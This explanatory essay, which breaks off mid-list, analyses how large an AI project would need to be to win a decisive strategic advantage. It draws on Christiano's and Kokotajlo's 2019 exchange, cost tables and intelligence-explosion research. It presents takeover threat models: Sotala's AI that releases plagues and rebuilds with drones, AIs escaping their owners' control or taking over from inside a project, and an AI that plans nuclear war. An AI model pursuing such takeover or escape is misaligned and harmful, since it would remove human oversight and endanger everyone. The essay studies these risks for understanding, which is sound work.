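# Company, state or coalition: how large an AI project would have to be to win outright

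## What it means for one AI project to win outright

Companies and governments are spending heavily, hoping to build AI systems that can do most of what people do, and eventually more. People who study the risks have argued for about two decades over whether one of these projects could get so far ahead that nobody else could stop it from taking over the world. Much of the dispute is about how large the winner would have to be beforehand, since a company with a few thousand employees starts with far fewer resources than the United States or an alliance of thirty countries.

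The standard term for winning outright is a *decisive strategic advantage*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when its lead in technology and other strengths is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Kaj Sotala, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, 2016). A *project* is an AI effort under one chain of command, and it may belong to a company, a state or several states. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, a reader's guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, that an AI program could lack a decisive strategic advantage even if all its copies together outperformed the rest of humanity. The single chain of command matters because, if ten thousand customers ran those copies for ten thousand purposes, the copies would form a large industry that nobody commanded.

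### Having the advantage and using it

The definition covers only ability, so a project could have a decisive strategic advantage for years and never act on it. Bostrom treats whether the holder goes on to form a *singleton* as a separate question. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced that word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything) was more likely to take that step than a human group. Attitude to risk is part of the reason. A government that faced equal odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably decline the bet, as one of Grace's readers observed, while an AI that cared only about the size of the prize might accept it.

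The few years when only the United States had atomic bombs are a natural test case, and readers of the guide disagreed about whether it could have used them to dominate the world. One held that the Americans could have bombed Soviet cities with their first few weapons and built more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would hardly have defeated it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, it was already a large fraction of the world. No small group inside the bomb project could have done the same.

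### One runaway project, or another Industrial Revolution

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation builds a better successor, and progress becomes very fast. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, based the older account of how a project wins on this idea. In their account, one project reaches the point of self-improvement before anyone else. Its AI then improves rapidly while the rest of the world continues at its usual pace, and the project has already won by the time a second one reaches the same point.

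In this picture, whether one project wins outright depends on how far it is ahead of the next. A faster takeoff widens the gap, while ideas that spread easily or a government that seizes the leader's winnings narrow it. Grace reports that in the historical cases Bostrom looked at, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. That is enough if the intelligence explosion takes less time than the lead. It may be enough even if two projects' explosions overlap, because growth accelerates and a project that starts slightly later can still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. The winner need not be large. Bostrom thought a small team might be able to put the necessary insights together if most of them are already in the open literature. He distinguished the number of people who do the work from the number who control it.

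In a note he contributed to Grace's guide, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies seldom give small groups the kind of advantage they would need to win outright. He reasoned that a small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. The group usually sells or leases its technology, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. In wartime, groups are less willing to sell because the buyer may be an enemy, but countries then form coalitions and share technology within them until at most a handful of factions remain.

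Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion below the guide, he added that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

Christiano allowed for an exception. If AI research went quickly and without warning from a small part of the world economy to most of what mattered, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01% to 90% simply because everyone had revalued what it owned. He thought this fairly unlikely, since it requires that hardly anyone see the change coming.

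By 2019 his slogan for what he expected instead was that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". In this debate, *soft takeoff* means AI-driven growth of that kind, continuous and spread over many projects that trade with and steal from one another. On this view, no project gets far ahead, and if one threatens to, the others combine against it.

Sotala had meanwhile questioned whether the speed of takeoff was the right thing to argue about. A hard takeoff, in which an AI reaches superhuman ability relatively quickly and escapes human control, would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage but may not be necessary. The AI needs some offensive ability that overwhelms the matching defence. Sotala imagines one that excels at biological warfare and is merely competent at production and logistics. It releases plagues, then rebuilds with drone factories that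 it bought legally. This scenario requires attack to take far fewer resources than defence, and an AI that can keep its own electricity running after the people who ran the power plants are dead. It doesn't require the AI to out-produce the world, which is what Christiano's 10,000-fold figure measures.

Christiano had already given a partial answer in 2014. War also takes large investments in personnel and equipment, and he thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize anyone else's. He granted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict against a completely unprepared world, but he would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

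### The exchange of 2019

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that Christiano's picture leaves room for an outright winner. He took the slogan as given and still put the chance that a single project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He thought an AI with the wrong goals might take over the world from inside the leading project, but he did not expect a human group to do so. He also thought a project that got its AI's goals right might hold back from taking over and use its lead to, for example, help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

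Kokotajlo drew his evidence from military history and scored it with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about nine times in ten. By Kokotajlo's rough guesses, Germany in 1939 stood 400 points above Poland, and the Axis powers in 1941 stood 300 points below the rest of the world combined. He also guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. More generally, he claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. In one of his clearest cases, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. By obsolete he meant that one ship of the new type could beat the combined fleet of the old.

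If a thirty-year lead would have been enough to win outright during the Industrial Revolution, then three years should be enough when everything moves 10 times faster, and a little under four months when it moves 100 times faster. No country got thirty years ahead of all the others in the nineteenth century. A few great powers were always near the front, and they kept each other in check. But leads of a few months to a few years are common between technology projects.

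Christiano's side usually replied that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that it does not have to. In his model, every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. If the world publishes 100 discoveries a year, while the leading project secretly makes 11 and the runner-up secretly makes 10, the leader accounts for fewer than one discovery in ten. But after five years it can use 555 discoveries and the runner-up 550, and the gap grows every year. It grows faster if projects with more discoveries make new ones more quickly, as they would in an intelligence explosion.

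All this assumes that the leader can keep its secrets and still pay its bills. Kokotajlo thought it could for several years. Soviet spies sat inside the American bomb project, he noted, and the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb of its own. (He later decided that his argument about hoarding, that is, keeping discoveries for one's own use, contained an important mistake.)

He also sketched how events might run. The leading AI companies go quiet, some with huge investments behind them and some under state ownership. The front-runner is a year ahead, but sales, leaks and spying cut its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but this is a slip, since at a speed-up of 10 to 100 times it would be worth 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches the thirty-year mark, and the sketch works, only if the speed-up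 is at least 60-fold, which is towards the upper end of Christiano's range.

Readers first disputed the history. One wrote that a German army of 1939 depended on the economy of 1939, and that the industry of 1910 could not have supplied fuel and steel of the right quality or in sufficient quantity. Until 1941 Germany also got goods from the Soviet Union that tsarist Russia could not have provided. Kokotajlo answered that the Germans would overrun western Europe before their economy collapsed and use the industry there, or else refit their own economy in a year or two and then conquer the world. The reader still disagreed, because Germany had begun the actual war without the reserves of fuel and munitions to finish such a conquest, and its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo, who described himself as an armchair general, conceded that this might be right.

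The objection matters for AI because a project that is years ahead in software must still buy its chips, power and materials from an economy that is not ahead. Another reader made a similar point, arguing that Kokotajlo's history is about states and his forecast is largely about companies, so the fair test would send one company back thirty years. A modern aircraft maker sent back might produce very little, because it depends on materials and parts from other firms that would not exist yet. This reader still thought Kokotajlo's conclusion held, partly because AI has more uses than most technologies.

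Another criticism was that the number thirty comes from the largest states, which are already not far from the size of the whole world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, or some seventeen doublings away from matching it, and thirty is no guide to how the project would get through those doublings. Kokotajlo countered with Hernán Cortés, who by his estimate landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and ruled it three years later, and with Francisco Pizarro, who did much the same in Peru. These conquests suggest that income is a poor measure of the power to conquer. But the Spaniards were helped by epidemics and by local rebels who joined them in large numbers, as readers of Grace's guide had pointed out years before. Kokotajlo replied to those readers that an AI would find allies too, perhaps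 by advising one side in a human war.

Kokotajlo had supposed that AI progress comes largely from rare, gifted people talking to one another. In the discussion under the post, Christiano expected most of it to come from *compute*, the computing power used to develop and run AI systems, along with energy, data and other software, much of which a project has to get from the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo wondered whether this helped Christiano's case. If progress depends mainly on compute, one project will have more of it than the others and should pull ahead for as long as its money lasts.

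Christiano's reply narrowed the dispute to who could run that project. He agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time if growth sped up. He did not think the same applied to a company, because a project with more compute than all the others would already account for so much of the world's spending that it would be a coalition of states.

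Kokotajlo concluded from this that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. He also considered a decisive strategic advantage much more likely for a project with state backing, since a government can tax a booming economy and use the revenue to fund secret research. But unlike Christiano, he still believed that a private company could gain such an advantage without a state's support.

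## The argument that the winner would be a state or a coalition

Christiano's case against a company takes up two sentences in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, and it leaves several steps unstated. In full, it would run roughly like this:

1. To win outright, a project needs more of the decisive inputs than everyone else combined.
2. Inputs that important already absorb a large share of the world's spending, unless the market badly misprices them.
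3. A project cannot make up for a smaller budget by keeping its discoveries to itself.
4. No company can command so large a share of the world's spending.
5. Often no single state can either, so the winner would have to be a coalition.

The *decisive inputs* are the things a project has to buy to win. Compute comes first, but energy, data, labour and factories may also count. Christiano called them "whatever bundle of inputs is about to let this project take over the world". A *coalition* is a group of states that pool their AI resources or jointly restrict other countries' access to them.

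Only the premise about spending and mispricing is in Christiano's own words. He thought he was taking the first premise from his opponent, Kokotajlo, because he read Kokotajlo's remark about a project with more compute than the others as meaning more than all the others combined. He argued elsewhere in the same discussion that hoarding isn't worthwhile. He gave no reasons for the last two premises, though his conclusion needs them.

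The claim that even a state is often too small is hard to reconcile with his concession about major world powers, so he can't have thought that a single state is always too small. Whether a state is too small depends on how much the inputs cost.

The premise about spending rests on how prices behave. If governments and investors come to believe that whoever holds most of the advanced chips will dominate everyone else, they will bid against one another, and chip makers will raise prices and build more factories. Spending is price times quantity, so it rises either way. If factories can make chips cheaply in any number, the price may stay low for a while, but the leader's rivals can then buy cheap chips too, and they will keep buying until the spending becomes a serious burden. So the decisive inputs should take a large share of world spending by the time somebody is close to winning, though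 not necessarily years before.

The exception is when sellers and other buyers don't foresee how valuable the decisive inputs will become. A project could then buy those inputs at prices that reflect only their everyday uses, as in Christiano's 2014 scenario of a sudden revaluation. He thought that anyone who relies on such a mispricing should explain why it would happen.

His use of the word "bundle" makes the premise hard to refute. If chips turn out to be a small part of world spending, a defender can always answer that the decisive bundle also includes power stations and robot factories. That may be true, but the wider the bundle, the harder it is to say in advance which purchases matter or who is ahead.

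### What a winning project would cost

Three numbers determine how large a state would have to be. Let *c* be the share of world spending that goes to the decisive inputs, *s* the share of those inputs that the winning project holds, and *n* the share of world output that its nation produces. The project then costs *s* × *c* of world output, and its nation has to pay

*s* × *c* / *n*

of its own output. (World spending and world output count as equal here.) Neither Christiano nor Kokotajlo put figures to any of this, so the ones below are purely illustrative.

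A project needs just over half of the decisive inputs to hold more than everyone else combined, so *s* is 50%. A state with an economy about the size of the United States' produces roughly a quarter of world output. The table gives each cost as a percentage of the payer's own output.

| Share of world spending on the decisive inputs | Cost of half the inputs to a state with 25% of world output | Cost of the other half to the rest of the world | Cost of half the inputs to a coalition with 55% of world output |
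|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 7% | 9% |
| 20% | 40% | 13% | 18% |
| 40% | 80% | 27% | 36% |

In the top row, a large state could win on something like a peacetime defence budget. In the third row it would need an effort that states have made only in major wars, and in the last row it would need 80% of its output, which no state has ever sustained. A coalition with 55% of world output could still win in the last row, but only just.

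To match the purchases of the rest of the world, a state with a quarter of world output must spend three times as large a share of its output as everyone else does, whatever the inputs cost. It can afford this when the inputs are cheap, but it needs partners when they are expensive. A coalition with more than half of world output can win while spending a smaller share of its output than its opponents do. Christiano could therefore believe both that a world power might pull ahead and that the winner might have to be a coalition.

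The table favors the state by treating all the inputs the nation pays for as if they went to a single project. If three companies in the same country each run their own project, two of them count among "everyone else", and the government would have to merge them or take them over before the national total applied to one project.

World output is very roughly $100 trillion a year, so half of the decisive inputs would cost $500 billion a year in the top row and $10 trillion in the third. The first would be an extraordinary budget for a company, but perhaps not an impossible one. The second is far beyond any company. Companies are therefore too small if the decisive inputs already take a large share of what the world spends, but not necessarily otherwise.

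Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, thought they would. He expected at least a tenth of world output to go into AI research, perhaps mostly for hardware, if that research made the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. He didn't see how any company, even Google, could invest that much without trying to make some short-term profit. A tenth of world output is the second row of the table, where half the inputs cost $5 trillion a year.

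Companies can grow. A later reader imagined a boom in which the revenue of a few AI and chip companies rises 50-fold while a typical company's only doubles. If one of those companies starts with 0.2% of the world's revenue, which is already very large, it ends with a little under 5%. If the decisive inputs took a fifth of world spending, half of them would cost 10% of world spending, about twice the company's entire revenue.

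Kokotajlo thought a company could win, but he doubted that anyone could take over the world by selling products, however good they were. He thought a company that grew so large would attract attention, and governments would nationalise or tax it, or competitors would copy it.

### More than all the rivals, or more than any one of them

Kokotajlo's main reply was that Christiano had misunderstood his question, which was about a project with more compute than any other single project. He believed that DeepMind had the largest compute budget of any AI project in 2019 and that this was still a tiny fraction of the world's total. A project could lead while others owned nearly all the compute, even if the world spent a large part of its income on compute.

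A project with, say, 15% of the inputs might beat the owners of the other 85% through economies of scale, meaning that the largest project gets more progress out of each dollar than the smaller ones do. Christiano anticipated this argument. He replied that if a dollar does more in the largest project than in the tenth-largest, the tenth's investors should move their money to the leader or sell out to it. The leader would then grow until it took a large part of all the spending, so the winner would still be the size of a state. If the money didn't move, something would have to be stopping it, which Christiano called "a really gigantic market failure". He didn't rule that out, but he thought the discussion should then be about why it was happening.

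Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether he was assuming such a market failure. He asked whether Christiano meant that the market would either fail or concentrate much of its spending in one project, which might then be big enough to take over the world just by selling things.

The failure is easy to explain at national borders, at least. An investor can move money from one American company to another, but the Chinese government will not send its AI budget to an American project just because that project would use the money better. Several states could therefore go on paying for separate projects, each too small to be efficient, as long as they distrust one another. Competition law might also keep companies' projects separate within a single country, but a government that wanted one large project could set that law aside. Kokotajlo's reading is therefore easier to defend when the contestants are states.

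His other answer was a model that didn't depend on economies of scale, in which the leader only has to discover more than the runner-up. Christiano objected that projects also buy one another's private discoveries, so a project that refuses to sell its discoveries has less money to buy theirs and ends up with less technology than its ordinary competitors.

The next table repeats the calculation assuming that a 15% share is enough, and adds a state that produces 4% of world output, about as much as Germany or Japan. The last column gives the yearly bill for a company that pays for everything itself.

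| Share of world spending on the decisive inputs | Cost of 15% of the inputs to a state with 25% of world output | Cost to a state with 4% of world output | Cost to a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 4% | $150 billion |
| 10% | 6% | 38% | $1.5 trillion |
| 20% | 12% | 75% | $3 trillion |
| 40% | 24% | 150% | $6 trillion |

A very large state no longer needs partners. Even in the last row, the project would take about a quarter of its output, which is painful, but states have managed as much in wartime. So the part of Christiano's conclusion about coalitions mostly no longer holds. The part about companies holds up better, because a very rich company might find $150 billion a year, but not $3 trillion. Mid-sized states do no better than companies once the inputs take a fifth of world spending, and in the last row such a state would have to spend more than it produces.

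Kokotajlo later suggested a higher share, writing in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. If 30% of the research requires 30% of the inputs, a state with a quarter of world output would pay 24% of its output if the inputs cost a fifth of world spending, and 48% if they cost two fifths. A company with unusually good researchers might do 30% of the research with a smaller share of the inputs. Kokotajlo didn't derive the 30% figure from anything, and it is best read as a guess.

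The 15% figure is also fragile because a project with that share of the inputs is the largest only if at least six others divide up the remaining 85%. That looks like a contest between companies. A state with 25% of world output that buys the decisive inputs at the same rate as everyone else already has 25% of them within its borders, and a second state with 17% of world output has 17%. If either government combined the inputs split among its firms into one project, a company with 15% would no longer be the largest.

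### Whether the largest share wins

Both readings assume that a project's share of purchased inputs is a fair measure of its power to win. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's review, a reader suggested treating control of more than half of world output as an upper limit on what an AI would need. With that much, it could probably take over by direct military force, without untested methods of persuasion or manipulation. Cleverer methods might need much less. The reader didn't know how to find the lower limit, except perhaps by asking how close any human has come to taking over the world by persuasion alone. Kokotajlo hoped that separate measures for separate skills would work better than a measure of total output.

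If having half of everything is enough to win but not necessary, Christiano's first premise is false as stated. A smaller project might win with a weapon or method that overwhelms the defence, as in Sotala's example of an AI that releases plagues.

One example of this kind still points to a state. A reader of the 2019 post imagined an AI without great general ability that was very good at choosing targets and planning a nuclear war. Many companies could build it, but the reader thought only the United States, Russia and China had arsenals large enough to gain much from it. If it added 1,000 points to its owner's strength on Kokotajlo's chess-style scale, the first of the three to have it would hold a decisive strategic advantage for a while. The reader doubted that the country would risk a first strike.

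A project could win this way with a small share of the world's compute, but it would have to be run by a state, or at least have a state's help, because companies can't buy nuclear arsenals. The same reader listed other assets that might combine with a mediocre AI, including large surveillance systems and secret military capabilities, and found that the largest military powers hold most of them. This is a second argument that the winner would be a state, and it does not depend on a premise about prices. It does not support the idea that the state would need partners.

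History offers some evidence that inputs matter more than designs. One reader, going from memory, disagreed with Kokotajlo's account of the battleship era. In the reader's recollection, a better design didn't seem to give a country much of an advantage, because every country with enough infrastructure switched to the new type and the arms race started again. If AI is like that, a leaked algorithm helps only those who have the data centres and factories to use it, and a project with a brilliant idea and few chips will soon face rivals running the same idea on many more. Software can be copied in minutes, while a warship takes years to build, but the copied software still needs hardware to run on.

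A side can also have far more of everything and fail. One participant compared the American invasion of Afghanistan to Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead, since most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The United States had every material advantage and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what lesson to draw for AI. The case at least suggests that the tables show only what a government would need for a chance to win, and not whether it could then rule the places it had beaten.

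### How a small project becomes a large one

The reader who counted seventeen doublings between a billion-dollar project and the whole world economy thought Kokotajlo's argument began too late, because it starts with a project only three doublings away from taking over the world and so leaves out most of what needs explaining.

In a soft takeoff everyone grows quickly, so a project has to increase its share of the world economy to get closer to dominating it. A company that grows tenfold while the world economy grows tenfold has the same share as before. If its share doubled every year, a project that spent $1 billion a year would need about sixteen years to reach half of the world economy, and one that spent $100 billion a year would need about nine. A state with a quarter of world output would need one year.

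Customers, investors or a government would have to supply the money for each doubling. A project three doublings short of half the world economy would account for about 6% of it, more than any national economy except those of the United States and China. It is hard to imagine a company reaching that size without governments taking an interest. So even someone who rejects Christiano's point about prices has to explain how a company would get through the last few doublings without becoming part of a state or taking control of one.

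Kokotajlo answered that he had been thinking of a country that was already large and grew fast through AI, which he said still counted as a soft takeoff that led to a decisive strategic advantage. But he thought a corporation, or an AI that had escaped its owners' control, could also gain such an advantage. The reader had wondered whether a country would then have to put all its resources into AI. On the illustrative figures above, it would have to put in between 2% and 80% of its national output, depending almost entirely on the price of the inputs.

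He did accept that a smaller contestant would need a lead of more than thirty years. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, and was less sure about the world of 1970. Estonia produces well under a thousandth of world output, so this is a bold guess, and the objection about fuel and steel would apply to it more strongly than to Germany. Even if the guess is right, a hundred-year lead becomes one to ten years when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, so a lead of a few months would not be enough for a project that small.

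Kokotajlo cited Cortés to show that income is a poor measure of the power to conquer. The reader replied that income is a better measure now than it was then, because people can buy much more of what they need. The reader added that AI companies don't obviously have a larger share of the world's military power than of its spending.

### Whether it would matter if something so large won

The same reader also objected that if the winner is almost as large as the world to begin with, we learn very little about AI from its victory. Such advantages are common, since everyone in the world except any one person could take over if they wanted to. This reader thought AI is worrying because something that starts out tiny might take over.

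Kokotajlo asked why that should be the only worry. He argued that it would be a big deal if AI-driven growth allowed the United States to take over the world, even though other things have made countries powerful before. He compared it to Britain's colonial conquests in the nineteenth century, and thought a repeat would be concerning if nobody had established good principles of government beforehand.

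The complaint is strong against a coalition with nine tenths of world output, but it is weak against a state with one quarter, such as the United States, which can't dominate the rest of the world today. If the United States could buy that ability for 2% of its output, as in the top row of the first table, AI would have greatly changed the balance of power, even with no tiny project involved.

Even if a very broad coalition won, how widely power was spread afterwards would depend largely on who controlled it. Christiano didn't see why the coalition should look very different from the world economy, or why a few people should control it. If he is right, its victory might leave power spread about as widely as before, apart from a fall in labour's share of income, which he expected in any case. Kokotajlo thought a coalition of AI projects would have to keep its discoveries from leaking to its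 rival, and could do so only by concentrating power in a few people, such as the chief executives and boards of the companies involved. Those people would then command most of the world's resources, which nobody does now.

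## Whether better software can replace a larger budget

Christiano's first premise measures a project by the inputs it buys, but two projects with the same chips don't necessarily get the same amount of work out of them. Suppose a project owns a share *s* of the world's AI chips, and its software is *m* times as efficient as everyone else's. It gets as much AI work done as all its rivals combined when

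*m* × *s* = 1 − *s*

A project with 15% of the chips needs software about 6 times as efficient as its rivals'. A project with 2% needs software 49 times as efficient, and one with 0.1% needs software nearly 1,000 times as efficient.

At the usual pace of progress, edges that large would take years to build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, and most of them lie between 3-fold and 10-fold a year. At those rates, a company with 2% of the chips would need a lead of between 20 months and three and a half years over everybody else. It could win on software with a shorter lead only if progress became much faster inside that company first.

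### Three feedback loops

AI can speed up its own development in more than one way. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

In the software loop, AI systems take over the work of an AI company's researchers, such as improving training methods and producing training data. Better software makes better AI, which improves the software further. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms like Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines TSMC uses). In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

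| Loop | Main delay | Odds that it accelerates by itself | Odds together with the loops above it | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make new chips | 65% | 75% | The same owners, plus the countries of the chip supply chain |
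| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% | The same groups, plus mining, construction, energy and other industry |

The three authors call these numbers very rough, and the odds assume that regulation and war don't interfere. They expect AI to automate the loops in the order shown in the table. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies can study their own researchers at work, whereas robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI.

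If the software loop is enough, the winner will be whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms. The authors think this would most likely happen in the United States, and that a large enough explosion could concentrate power in a single company. The chip technology loop depends on chip makers, so it would also give influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. That group looks much like Christiano's coalition. The chip production loop would spread power even more widely and favour countries that can build quickly, including China and Saudi Arabia.

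Christiano could therefore be wrong about companies if most progress comes from software, and right about them if progress has to wait for chips and factories. Software has enough room to improve for either outcome. Forethought estimates, with wide uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reached physical limits. A thousandfold gain would be enough to make up for having only 0.1% of the chips, as long as no other project shared in it.

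In one of the essay's scenarios, software improves by a factor of about 1,000 in a short burst, then progress slows and depends on chips and factories. The leading company would have to use the burst to gain a lasting advantage, such as factories or political influence. Once its rivals' software caught up, the size of each side's chip supply would matter again.

### The condition for acceleration

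Once AI systems do all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the company may need the additional researchers just to keep improving the software at the same rate. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research input more than doubles the software's efficiency. If it exactly doubles efficiency, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it raises efficiency by less than that, progress slows.

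Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The central figure only just favours acceleration, and the range allows anything from a quick fade to an extremely fast explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on separate estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals reach below 1. (The paper has 22 authors, among them Davidson, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.)

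Chan and colleagues also estimated how quickly progress would speed up. In their model, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to efficiency raised to the power λ − β, where λ measures how much more progress additional researchers bring and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averaging over the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, AI progress reaches ten times its present pace after about a year and a half.

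A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. This is odd, because people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work, which is why most models of research cap λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The conclusion still holds, but a rival has half a year longer to respond.

Acceleration of this kind can turn a modest lead into a large one. On the original schedule, a project that starts six months before its rivals has software about 2.6 times as efficient as theirs when they start. Seventeen months after the project starts, its software is about 35 times as efficient as theirs, so with 3% of the world's chips it could do slightly more AI work than the owners of the other 97%.

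In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to doubt that the schedule would hold for long. In the equations that researchers commonly use, progress can reach infinity at a fixed date. Ord shows that this requires the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. He also shows that bigger improvements in each generation can't make up for a fixed delay. He expects the fastest period to end when developers can't shorten the loop any further.

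On Chan and colleagues' schedule, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while training a frontier model can currently take three months or more. Developers could avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving a finished model or by finding ways to train faster, but Chan and colleagues don't know how far either method can go. To win outright, a project only needs enough doublings to make up for its small share of the chips before training time starts to limit its progress.

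### Whether experiments need more chips

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If AI matched human experts and took no more computing power to run than it does today, OpenAI's chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

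However, those 20 million researchers would not bring any chips for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so if experiments are the scarce resource, most of the new researchers would be waiting to run theirs. A project with more chips could then beat one with better software, as Christiano's premise implies.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when the relative price of compute falls by 1%. If it is above 1, compute and researchers can largely replace each other, and if it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other.

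Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which means researchers could replace compute fairly easily. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted experiments close to the size of the best current models, which require more compute as the models grow. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

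With the elasticity at 2.58, a software intelligence explosion (one that runs on roughly the existing chips) is possible if research yields large enough improvements. If the elasticity were below 1, improvements would also have to become easier to find as software gets better. But then a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

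We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company had always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, the results would still hold. If it changed over time, both results could be wrong, and they warn that the result for large experiments could be badly wrong. The large-experiments version also has training compute on both sides of its equation, so its close fit to the data is weak evidence that it is right.

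Work from 2026 has not resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest that AI companies give some teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model with two separate benefits of better AI, which lets each chip do more research and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. The paper acknowledges that compute for experiments may also be a bottleneck, but leaves a full account of this to future work.

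Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and more research might improve those predictions. If it does, skill could replace at least some of the chips.

Some algorithms may also be useful only with a lot of compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress in algorithms helped large training runs far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's abilities only up to a limit set by the compute used in training. In that case, a company with a fixed stock of chips would reach the limit and stop improving, however good its algorithms were. But researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected to have more chips every year,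 and they might have found different ones if the supply had been fixed.

### How much AI research AI already does

The AI companies' own measures of automation rose quickly in 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also reported that in August, AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% a few months earlier. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

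These figures show how much the companies use AI, but not how much faster their research goes. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4 times when the company tested its Claude Mythos Preview model. Both estimates are based on people's own impressions, and a 2025 study by METR researchers found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

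The systems are also uneven at research. In Anthropic's April 2026 tests of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, while Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether all this adds up to a loop that could sustain itself. By a self-sustaining acceleration they mean one that continues without additional people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the result is greater than 1:

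- The return to research. They put this at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year.
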